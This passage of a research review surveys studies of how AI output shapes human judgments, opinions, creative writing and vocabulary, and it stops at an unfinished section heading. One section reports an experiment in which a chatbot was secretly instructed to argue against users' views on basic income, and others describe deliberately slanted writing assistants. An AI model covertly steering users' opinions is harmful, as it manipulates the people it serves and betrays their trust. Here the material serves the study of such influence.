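Researchers study which ideas people pick up from AI by showing AI output to some participants but not others, then comparing what the two groups think, write or do. Most of these experiments take less than an hour. One ran for 12 weeks, and a few passed the participants' work on to other people.

### Learning a machine's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) starts with a small error that people make without AI. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. Most of the excess came in the first quarter of the session, and participants largely corrected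 the error with practice.

Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65 percent of new groups as sad. The same kind of network had almost no bias when trained on correct answers, so the bias came from the human answers, which were right only 63 percent of the time. To test this, they trained the network on random answers, 53 percent of which were "sad", and it classified every group as sad. When the faces don't help predict the answer, a network is right most often if it always gives the more common one. In the iterated-learning model, the learners who always chose the most likely hypothesis exaggerated a slight prior for the same reason.

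Finally, new participants judged 300 groups of faces. Each time, they gave an answer, saw a partner's answer and could then change theirs. The table shows how often their first answer was "more sad" and how often they changed their answer when the partner disagreed.

| Source of the partner's answers | What participants were told | First block | Last block | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
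| Network | AI | 51% | 61% | 33% |
| Network | Another person | 51% | 55% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49% | 55% | 32% |
| People | Another person | 51% on average | No upward trend | 11% |

When people were told that their partner was the network, they took on about three quarters of its excess bias. This showed in answers they gave before seeing the network's, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying.

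The human partners had a smaller bias to pass on (55 percent of their answers were "sad"), which makes the comparison with them less direct. But the same human answers did make participants more biased when participants believed the answers came from AI. Part of the effect therefore depends on people's trust in machines, which could change.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but this experiment completed the feedback loop only once. Nobody trained a second network on the newly biased answers to see whether it would exceed 65 percent.

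Accurate AI improved people's judgments. In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. After five blocks with a program that overestimated by 25 points, their estimates were about 5 points too high. Other participants' average error fell by 3.6 points after five blocks with an accurate program. People who tried both programs were influenced equally by each, but believed the biased one had influenced them less.

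The last experiment used Stable Diffusion, whose pictures of financial managers showed white men 85 percent of the time. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing such pictures. The share who chose white men rose from 32 to 38 percent, while it fell by one percentage point in a control group that saw abstract patterns. The pictures clearly influenced the answers, but the control group saw no pictures of managers, so the experiment doesn't show that AI pictures have more influence than stock photographs with the same imbalance. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected, since they answered the same question twice with pictures of financial managers in between.

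### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Writing assistants can influence people more directly, by offering words for an opinion they are still forming. In an early test, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant set up to favor one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the writers' answers to a later survey.

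People might accept a slanted suggestion just to finish faster, which would change the post without changing their minds. The survey suggests that their views shifted too, although they may also have wanted their answers to match what they had just written.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) analyzed 1,290 writing sessions to see which ideas such assistants bring up. A positive assistant often suggested global connections, news and learning. A critical one suggested addiction, bullying and loneliness. Both suggested contact with friends and family, a topic that can support either side. The topics in people's finished texts shifted with the suggestions. An assistant can therefore amplify particular considerations as well as an overall opinion, and a writer who rejects the assistant's opinion may still discuss its topics.

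Later experiments extended the result to more contested issues. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that, in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, participants' attitudes moved towards the position of a biased autocomplete tool. The issues included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarizes earlier research in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced opinions more than shorter ones.

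The researchers deliberately slanted these assistants, and the participants had agreed to write about the issue. Neither is usually true when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to everyday use. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 people into groups and secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others kept the ordinary assistant for eight more weeks, and some of these users then had a single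 conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.49. Velez and colleagues also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot measure. The open conversation moved 21 percent of the vote, and the covert arguments moved 1 percent, with a margin of error that included zero.

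One reason is that covert arguments were rare. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in the covert group never encountered it, although the researchers had tried to create openings. They had picked a subject related to jobs and money, and after five weeks they added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page.

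The rarity of the covert arguments does not fully explain their weaker effect. Even among people they reached, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings encountered more than twice as many covert arguments as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Each mention was also brief, and the sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

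The timing of the survey favored the open conversation, because people answered immediately after it, while many of the covert mentions were days or weeks old by then. Among people who had a conversation where basic income could naturally come up in the day before the final survey, the covert effect was about three times the overall figure. The researchers chose this group afterwards, based on how people had used the assistant, so the result only weakly suggests that the effect fades.

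The experiment is reassuring about a company that tries to slip an opinion into unrelated conversations. Although the attempt was restrained, users rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. But the biases that audits find can also appear when users ask about the topic directly. A model that compares time to a river can do so whenever someone asks for a metaphor about time, and a slanted answer about basic income reaches the people who asked about it. Such answers probably have an effect somewhere between the two results, since they are more detailed than a passing remark but aren't intended to change anyone's mind.

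### Better stories that are more alike

In creative work, the worry is more that people will all adopt the same idea than that they will adopt a false belief. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote without help, one could ask GPT-4 for a single three-sentence story idea, and one could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories.

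Access to five AI-generated ideas raised stories' novelty ratings by 8 percent and their usefulness ratings by 9 percent. Usefulness included a story's chances of becoming a published book. The writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test gained the most, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

The stories were also more similar to one another. On a 100-point scale based on embeddings, access to one idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the others in its group, about a tenth of the 8.1-point range across all unaided stories. Being able to request five ideas increased similarity nearly as much, by 0.72 points. Stories in both AI groups were about 5 percent closer to GPT-4's ideas than unaided stories were, which suggests that writers stayed close to the idea they received.

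Embeddings also reflect tone and style, as Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out about comparisons between models. That objection is weaker here because GPT-4 supplied only a starting idea.

Other studies mostly agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 measurements from 19 studies and found a small increase in similarity. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average as d = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen AI-assisted work would be more typical than a randomly chosen unassisted one about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if AI made no difference. An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found a much larger loss of diversity, equivalent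 to about 73 percent on the same comparison. Its 28 studies covered three different outcomes, so the estimate for diversity may rest on only a few of them.

De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a stronger effect in tasks that narrowly limit the subject of the answers than in open-ended ones. According to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, they compare it to fixation, the long-known tendency of people to produce something like an example they have seen. AI adds scale because so many people see examples from the same few models.

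Similarity scores show that works are converging, but not what they are converging on. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment that does show a direction. As its title indicates, AI suggestions made people's writing more Western in style and less culturally distinctive. If this holds widely, AI assistance will amplify Western forms of expression even in text that people outside the West write themselves.

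### When AI ideas add variety

One large experiment found the opposite effect on diversity. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues asked 844 people for creative uses of everyday objects such as a tire or a shoe. Before answering, each participant ranked six example ideas. In the control chains, all the examples came from people, and each new answer became an example for the next participants. In other chains, ChatGPT ideas replaced some or most of the human ones. Each chain restarted after 20 people.

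When people saw only human examples, ideas became more alike as the chains went on, by about 0.4 points per step on a 100-point scale. When they saw many ChatGPT ideas, ideas became slightly more varied. The full set of answers was also more varied than in the chains with only human examples, whether or not the researchers had labeled the AI ideas. Showing people only a few AI ideas had little or no effect. An automatic classifier rated the answers as equally original in all conditions.

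The conflict with Doshi and Hauser is probably due mainly to the different comparison groups. Their unaided writers worked alone, so nothing made their stories more alike. Ashkinaze's control participants saw one another's ideas and were already converging. Suppose ten people think separately about uses for a tire. Showing them all the same suggestion, a flower planter, will make their answers more alike. But if the ten have been listening to one another and have nearly all settled on a swing, suggesting a planter will add variety.

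The ChatGPT ideas also came from outside the chain, since the model never received the participants' answers, so they had much the same role as fresh human data in the anchoring example. Ideas from people outside the chain might have added as much variety, but the experiment didn't test this, so it can't show that the added variety came from anything special about AI.

Two other differences may have contributed. Ashkinaze and colleagues emphasize that their participants only saw AI ideas mixed with human ones, whereas people in most other studies worked with a model. Ashkinaze's participants also did an open-ended task, and De Rooij and Biskjaer found weaker homogenization in tasks of that kind.

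The variety of the AI's suggestions also affects how varied people's stories are. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) points out that participants in earlier experiments had all in effect worked with the same AI partner. It repeated Doshi and Hauser's story task with 300 plots that a model had written in the roles of ten different characters. According to the published version (2026), people who received these plots wrote stories about as varied as those of people without AI, and possibly more varied when they received just one plot. So taking ideas from AI doesn't have to reduce variety, but somebody has to arrange for different users to get different ideas, and individual users have little reason to do that.

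### Which step a person performs

When several people and models work on the same text, the order of their contributions also matters. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, produced short stories in chains with separate steps for planning, writing, and two rounds of reviewing and revising. Some chains used only people, some used only GPT-4 Turbo, and others gave people one kind of step and left the rest to the model. 333 people contributed to 427 drafts and revisions.

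Raters gave the AI stories 5.1 out of 7 for creativity and the human stories 4.4. But the human stories were much more varied. On a scale where 0 means that all stories from the same prompt have the same meaning, the human stories scored 0.53 and the AI stories 0.19. Given a prompt about a machine becoming conscious, two separate AI chains produced stories about a researcher who treats the machine as compensation for losing his daughter.

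The mixed chains fell in between:

| Step done by people | Variety of final stories | Change since first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Writing | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 | Small rise |
| Revising | 0.40 | +0.23 |

The paper's text also gives 0.40 for reviewing in one place, but this is evidently an error, since the same passage gives 0.21.

Human reviewers added almost no variety, because the model mostly didn't follow their advice. Human planners and human writers produced about equally varied first drafts, but more of the planners' variety survived the model's revisions, probably because the model rarely changes a plot. Paraphrasing made up 44 percent of the changes in the all-AI chains, while people more often removed parts of the story or gave them a new function. A human plan adds variety to the plot, whereas much of the variety from a person writing from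 an AI plan is in the wording, which the model then smooths out.

Human revisers added the most variety, but some of this may be variety in wording rather than ideas. The measure responds to both, and no model paraphrased the text after the humans revised it. Their stories also had the lowest creativity ratings of the four mixed conditions, though the differences among the four were not statistically significant.

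The human chains show that retelling can both create and reduce variety. One draft drifted so far from the prompt that it described a young man sleeping on a bench. The next person turned this into an AI waking to its first conscious experience, and the creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. That change resembles the inventive misreadings in Breithaupt and colleagues' chains. Overall, though, the human stories became less varied as people revised stray drafts to bring them back to the prompt.

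Li and colleagues used an old model and settings that favored predictable text. When they repeated the all-AI chains with more randomness, the stories became more varied but were still less varied than the human ones. If the finding about planning holds for newer models, a web page that a chatbot writes from a person's notes should keep more of her ideas than a page she writes from a chatbot's outline, though an AI-text detector would be more likely to flag the first page.

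### A useful strategy that outlasted the machines

People can also learn things from a machine that they would rarely have found on their own. Professional Go players seem to have done this, but they still consult the programs. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested whether a machine's discovery can survive among people who no longer have access to the machine.

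The 1,155 participants played a game of ten moves through a network, each of which gained or lost points. Always taking the best immediate reward earned at most 2,000 points. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points each, which led to moves worth 400 points and a possible total of 2,650. A small program found this strategy in about five minutes of training on 1,000 networks. People tend to avoid losses, and only one of the 600 participants in groups without machines found the strategy.

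The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were copies of the program. Players in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from and practiced that player's moves. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

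In 9 of the 15 populations that began with machines, people still used the strategy in the final generation, although no machine had played since the first. It disappeared from the other six. In each later generation of these 15 populations, 30 to 50 percent of people could explain the strategy in writing, so many had understood it and were not just repeating moves.

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery lasts only if it is hard for people to find, easy for them to learn and visibly better than the alternatives. They had to adjust the game to meet these conditions, because in pilot versions people either found the strategy without help or couldn't learn it. In simulations, good strategies also failed to spread when scores were too noisy for players to tell who was doing well.

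The third condition is the hardest to meet outside games. Players could compare the scores of the five players they could learn from, and 87 percent chose the highest scorer. A metaphor, a stereotype or a political argument has no such score, so people copy it for other reasons, such as its familiarity or its source. The experiment is therefore good evidence that useful ideas can spread from machines through people, particularly in fields such as programming or engineering where results are easy to check, but much weaker evidence that good ideas will prevail in general. The program had also learned by trial and error instead of from human writing, and was not a language model.

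### After the session ends

Like the tests on readers of relayed texts, most of these experiments measured people within minutes of exposure. Glickman and Sharot did not check whether their participants were still biased the next day. The best evidence on how long such changes last comes from a side experiment in which Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favorable or balanced. The favorable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 60 percent of that shift remained three weeks later. For creative work, De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs that people's ideas can stay more alike after they stop using AI, but they describe this only as a possibility.

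Participants in laboratory experiments also read the AI's answers because the task requires it, whereas many people in the eight-week experiment never encountered the argument. The chains have a similar limitation, because the researchers automatically passed each contribution to the next person. Outside the laboratory, people decide what to repeat, and Acerbi's comparison of retelling and sharing found that the two can follow different biases.

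An hour-long experiment is also too short for people to grow tired of AI ideas. Someone may happily use the first suggestion they see about a lighthouse keeper, but avoid lighthouses after seeing fifty. Repeated exposure could equally make such stories seem normal. Only observations over months or years can show which happens, and for which ideas.

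## Field measurements: words, style and meaning in human speech and writing

The word "delve" could become more common in newsletters because chatbots wrote some of them, because people picked up the word from chatbots, or because it had already been gaining popularity for years. All three would produce the same rise in usage, but only the second is an AI habit spreading through people. Field studies cover far more people and time than an hour-long experiment, but they have to separate these explanations.

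### "Delve" in unscripted speech

Live speech largely avoids the problem of AI-written text because speakers can't paste a chatbot's words into a conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines podcasts. Its July 2026 version covers 824,634 English-language episodes, or 737,083 hours, published between 2017 and April 2026. The researchers kept only episodes in which at least two speakers took turns, then used an audio classifier to remove conversations that sounded scripted.

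Researchers had GPT models polish scientific abstracts and compared the results with the originals to find which words ChatGPT uses unusually often. In one set of abstracts, polishing by GPT-3.5 raised the odds that "delve" would appear about 380-fold.

They accounted for existing trends with synthetic control, which estimates how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never been released. They began with words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor avoids, and excluded the 20 closest in meaning to "delve", since people might say "delve" in place of a word like "explore". From the rest they chose the 100 "donor" words whose popularity had changed most similarly to that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT. They then calculated the weighted average of these donors that best matched the history of "delve" over that period. The same weighted average after November 2022 is the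 prediction. If the predicted share of episodes containing "delve" is 1.6 percent and the actual share is 2.3 percent, the word is 44 percent above expectation.

That was the actual excess in science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, though the two percentages are invented. It did not last:

| Podcast category | "Delve" after 13–18 months | Last six months of data |
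|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |
| Sports | −7% | not given |

The researchers repeated the procedure for each of the 100 donor words, treating each as if ChatGPT had favored it. None departed from its prediction as much as "delve" did in science and technology.

Other words rose along with "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common than predicted, 13 of them clearly. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained elevated. The researchers found no comparable change when they repeated the analysis using various earlier months as ChatGPT's release date, which is good evidence against an existing trend.

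The typical effect is small, however. The average change in slope implies that the 36 words were about 11 percent more common after 18 months than their earlier trends would predict. The paper also reports a median peak of about 50 percent, but that figure uses each word's highest point, so it exaggerates the usual increase.

Some AI-written text may also have got through the filter. The classifier checked only the middle 12.5 minutes of each episode, but a single "delve" anywhere in the episode counted. A host who read out an introduction written by ChatGPT and then chatted freely for an hour could therefore add to the rise. Counting words only in that middle section would test this.

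Yakura and colleagues suggest that "delve" later declined because speakers began to avoid it once it became known as a sign of AI writing, and because OpenAI's newer models used it less. The first explanation fits the timing better. The excess peaked around mid-2024, when the new GPT-4o still multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 40, and the word did not become rarer in edited abstracts than in the originals until GPT-5. In the general sample, "delve" hardly rose but then fell well below its predicted level, so avoidance seems to have spread further than adoption, although predictions become less reliable the further they extend beyond 2022.

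### Picking up a chatbot's word for a cup

The podcasts can't show whether speakers got these words from chatbots, from AI-written articles or from one another. Yakura's team therefore ran an experiment with 496 people. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw six pictures and had to find the one a chatbot described. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use, such as "mug" or "cup", and each chosen word came up four times. After each round, the participant described the picture aloud.

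Participants used the chatbot's word 61 percent of the time and the alternative 17 percent. After three minutes of arithmetic and other puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot, and still used its word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. When asked which word they preferred, they picked the chatbot's 63 percent of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

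Because the researchers assigned the words at random, earlier trends can't explain the difference. But participants already knew both words, and the test came only minutes later. They also described the new pictures for an imagined future player of the same game, so some may have treated "mug" as the game's label for that object. The effect was about as large as in earlier studies of conversations between people. A chatbot may influence a person's word choice no more than a friend does, but hundreds of millions of people talk to the same few models.

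### News in 34 languages

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) looked for the same kind of change in written news. For each language, Juzek gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its endings with the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs with similar meanings were among the words the model overused most in 24 of the 34 languages.

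Juzek then tracked the 20 most overused words in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their use rose by an average of 15.1 percent, while the use of comparison words, which the model and journalists used equally often, fell by 4.5 percent. In the ten languages with data back to 2012, some of the overused words had already been slowly becoming more common, and their use rose faster after 2022. This suggests that AI strengthened some existing trends.

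Individual languages differed greatly from the average. The favored words rose by 89 percent in Romanian and 71 percent in German, but fell by 33 percent in Persian and 30 percent in Japanese. The collection consists of shuffled sentences with no record of their sources, so a change in which news sites it includes could produce swings of this size. It also provides no way to tell articles that ChatGPT wrote from articles by journalists who have started to write like ChatGPT. The average also depends on which words are counted, and for the 50 most overused words it is a rise of 9.9 percent.

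### Scientific papers

Changes are larger in scientific writing, where researchers often use chatbots to edit or draft text. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) uses telltale words to estimate that AI influenced 15.3 percent of that field's abstracts in 2024 and 26.9 percent in 2025. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) gives figures of 41.9 percent for 2025 and 72.1 percent for 2026.

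The Korean study compared each 2026 abstract with the most similar older one from the same journal and found almost the same difference in vocabulary, so a shift in topics probably didn't cause it. An increase in translated papers didn't explain it either, because typical signs of translation had become rarer. But when the study counted only words that three language models all classed as style, the gap between old and new abstracts shrank from 33.0 percentage points to 14.7, so although the increase is real, its size depends on which words count as style.

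*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compares changes in real papers with changes in text that a model had modified. "Prompt" became about nine times as common in real papers, presumably because researchers now write about prompting chatbots. The words that increased most in the model-modified text include "enhance" and "utilize", but not "prompt".

"Underscore" became about 21 times as common in the papers but declined among podcasters, even though ChatGPT favors it nearly as strongly as "delve". So a word can become much more common in writing without entering people's speech, and the increase in papers probably comes mostly from models. Estimates of AI use based on telltale words can be too high or too low, because they count authors who have picked up AI vocabulary themselves and miss those who delete it from AI drafts.

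Two other studies caution against reading too much into a few conspicuous words. Scientific prose was already changing before 2022, so *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) tested whether the rate and direction of change shifted after that year, using more than 600,000 abstracts. Both shifted, towards longer words and lower readability among other things, but the study can't attribute this to AI. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that slightly over a thousand of the tens of millions of distinct words in its collection changed, and describes the overall vocabulary as largely unchanged. That comparison understates the change, because most distinct words in any large collection are very rare. A better measure would be how much of the total text those thousand words make up.

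### Do writing styles become more alike?

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) measures variety in writing style instead of tracking particular words. The final version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, uses over 880,000 texts. The field data are Reddit stories, local news articles from the site Patch, and abstracts of computer science preprints. The researchers scored each text's complexity from features such as how often it repeats words and how far apart grammatically linked words are. They calculated how much these scores varied each month.

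After ChatGPT's release, this variance declined in all three collections. In the abstracts, it had already been falling and then fell faster. Among Reddit stories, it declined steadily, with no sudden drop. At Patch, it fell abruptly right after the release, probably too early for many contributors to have adopted ChatGPT, so something else may have changed there.

The researchers also tested whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helped predict later variance. It did for the abstracts and Reddit, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the test based each prediction on the previous 20 months and had only 83 months of data. Even a reliable prediction wouldn't show whether people imitated AI, since the collection includes AI-written texts. Recalculating the variance without the texts that a detector flags would help separate human imitation from the direct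 effect of AI-written texts.

The paper's best-known figure, a 21 to 50 percent fall in variance, comes from an experiment rather than from these field data. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Variance fell by 16 to 51 percent in 11 of the main table's 12 combinations of model, instruction and collection, and rose by 23 percent in the other, where Llama corrected the grammar of abstracts. So models usually make styles more alike when they rewrite everything, but the fall on a real website depends on how many people use them and how.

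### Whose style remains

Sourati and colleagues also tested how rewriting affects clues about the author. They trained classifiers to guess traits such as age, sex, political party and personality from people's own writing, then applied them to rewritten versions. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 on average but stayed above chance. The classifiers' errors skewed toward judging writers to be older, male and Democratic, with stronger moral concerns and less empathy.

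The paper interprets this as amplification of dominant groups' styles. The evidence is weaker for age, sex and party than for the general loss of clues, because those three classifiers were trained on US Congress speeches dating back to the 1870s. A "Democrat" in that collection is not necessarily a liberal. Rewriting may also make a speech look more modern, which could change the prediction for reasons unrelated to politics. Testing the classifiers on recent writing by ordinary people would show whether the pattern holds.

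Some of the clues that the paper counts as lost hardly changed. In the original essays, extraverts used slightly more pronouns, with a correlation of 0.064. After rewriting, the correlation was 0.055 and no longer statistically significant. Other clues weakened more, such as women's tendency to use more negative emotion words than men.

### Does polishing change the meaning?

Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting preserves the core content, whereas *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* concludes that even light editing alters the meaning. The two studies gave models different work and measured meaning differently:

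| | Sourati and colleagues | *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | About 10,400 stories, abstracts, essays, posts and other texts | 86 student essays about self-driving cars |
| Request | Rephrase, correct or polish | Revise, correct, complete or expand, often using an expert's feedback |
| Models | GPT-3.5, Llama 3, Gemini Pro | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku |
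| Test of meaning | Similarity of each rewrite to its original | Size and direction of the change, compared with the student's own revision |

In the first study, 87 percent of the similarity scores were above 0.95 out of 1. Four of its authors also compared 20 pairs of Reddit texts and rated nearly all of them very similar. In the second study, students made small changes to their essays in different directions, while the models made large changes in the same direction.

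Both results can be true, because an edit can change a text's argument while keeping its topic and events. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the "persistent cons", so America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. This edit reverses a claim but changes few words, so it would barely lower a similarity score for the whole essay.

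The second study's measure has the opposite weakness, because it uses embeddings, which respond to tone as well as ideas. The models made the essays much more impersonal, removing 31 to 56 percent of the pronouns even when told to edit as little as possible. Some of the apparent shift in meaning may therefore be a shift in formality. The expert feedback could also have led to changes of substance, although emotional wording changed even more without it.

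Rephrasing is less likely to change the meaning of a story than of an argument, because an editor can improve a story's sentences while keeping every event. In an argument, deleting "I" or softening a conclusion can change the position. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the first study, reports that models make styles more similar "without changing the overall meaning". That description is reasonable for the overall topic, but the researchers didn't check whether each claim stayed the same.

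In a trial in the second study, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five had no AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini as they liked. The proportion of neutral essays was 69 percent higher among heavy users than among people without AI. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants with access chose how much to use the model. People with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let the model write, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the neutrality the model caused.

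Peer reviews provide better field evidence. The same researchers compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a large AI conference, each with one review that a detector classified as human and one that it classified as AI-generated. Scores were a full point higher on average in the AI-generated reviews, which focused less on clarity and significance and more on reproducibility and scalability. Differences between papers can't explain this because both reviews were of the same paper, but reviewers who rely on AI may also be more lenient or less interested. AI-written text appears to be changing which qualities count as good research, though this comparison doesn't measure whether human reviewers are adopting the same criteria.

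### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that people and AI may confirm each other's beliefs until alternatives disappear and false beliefs become permanent. In their mathematical model, 100 people and one AI estimate an unknown number. Each person takes a new, imperfect measurement every round. The AI combines people's beliefs, weighting each by λ₁. People combine the AI's answer with their own measurements, weighting the answer by λ₂. People overlook that the answer already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice.

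One trip around this loop multiplies the influence of old evidence by

100 × λ₁ × λ₂

If both weights are 0.05, the result is 0.25, so the echo fades and everyone approaches the truth. If both are 0.2, the result is 4, so the echo grows exponentially while new measurements add only a fixed amount of evidence per round, and early errors become permanent.

The threshold looks easy to cross because the AI treats 100 people as 100 independent sources and adds up their confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 0.01, and lock-in would require λ₂ above 1, meaning people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to discount each opinion more as the number of opinions grows.

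Their simulations replace the numbers with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano each held an opinion and repeatedly consulted another copy, which was presented to them as an expert but only summarized the group's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the copies how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence. The same model also played every part, so the results may reflect the opinions it tends to drift toward as much as how people would behave.

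The field evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models on a free website. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. They tested whether the trend in the variety of concepts changed when the site switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. At the last switch, however, four of the six measures they tried showed no significant drop.

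The hypothesis attributes the drops to new versions that have learned from people's recent views and reinforce them, making users' ideas less varied. Qiu and colleagues assume that each version had learned from such data, but don't show it. A switch to a new version can also change who uses the site and for what. If ten people each send one message on a different topic, two randomly picked messages (possibly the same one twice) have a 90 percent chance of concerning different topics. If a better model then attracts ten more people who all want help with sermons, the chance falls to 72.5 percent, even though nobody's views have changed.

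The researchers argue that most such influences change gradually and so shouldn't produce a sudden turn at the switch. But a new version can change what people use the site for on the same day. People may also have been using the two models for different tasks, since over the whole period, variety in moral, political and religious topics fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5.

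A better test follows the same people over time. Qiu and colleagues did this for the most active 1 percent of users, accounting for language, date and other factors. All six measures declined after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not (p = 0.07). Following the same people rules out new users as the cause of that decline, but a person might still use a new version for different work.

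Less varied messages also don't mean that people agree more. Two users who both ask about abortion may hold opposite views, and someone who asks about fewer topics may have found a regular use for the chatbot. The drops are therefore weak evidence that beliefs are locking in, but they are a reason to run the experiment that Qiu and colleagues recommend, in which a company or a browser extension randomly varies the answers people receive.

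### From words to ideas

The podcast results show that AI habits can enter speech, but saying "delve" instead of "explore" conveys almost no new content and doesn't mean the speaker has adopted a new belief. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that uniform language may also narrow people's perspectives and reasoning. That is possible, but the word counts don't test it.

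Beliefs also seem harder to pass on than words. Participants in the picture game adopted "mug" after hearing it four times, but in Velez and colleagues' experiment, eight weeks of covert arguments about basic income changed opinions very little. People often have reasons to resist a political argument that they don't have for a word like "mug".

Some of the words that models favor carry a judgment. "The minister said the bridge would reopen" reports a statement, while "the minister emphasized the importance of reopening the bridge" adds that reopening it is important and that she thinks so. If models make this change in thousands of articles, readers will see more claims of importance. Juzek's counts fit that possibility but don't show how often the facts being reported included no such claim.

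Ideas from AI systems can also spread without the words typical of AI writing. A journalist might take her list of the best movies from ChatGPT, or an editor might remove every "delve" from an AI draft but keep all of its arguments.

Researchers could apply synthetic control to claims instead of words. They would pick claims that chatbots make unusually often, match each with others that were equally popular before 2022, and count both in unscripted speech. This would be harder than counting words, because people can express a claim in many ways and news events can suddenly make it popular.

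## Tracing particular ideas: errors, planted claims, AI personas and stories about AI

Most claims are hard to trace because people word them in many ways. A few have such unusual wording, or such a well-documented origin, that researchers can recognize the copies. An idea completes the loop in three steps: a model learns it, people pick it up from the model's output, and a later model learns it from what those people publish. Researchers have not documented all three steps in any of the cases below.

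### A nonsense phrase in scientific papers

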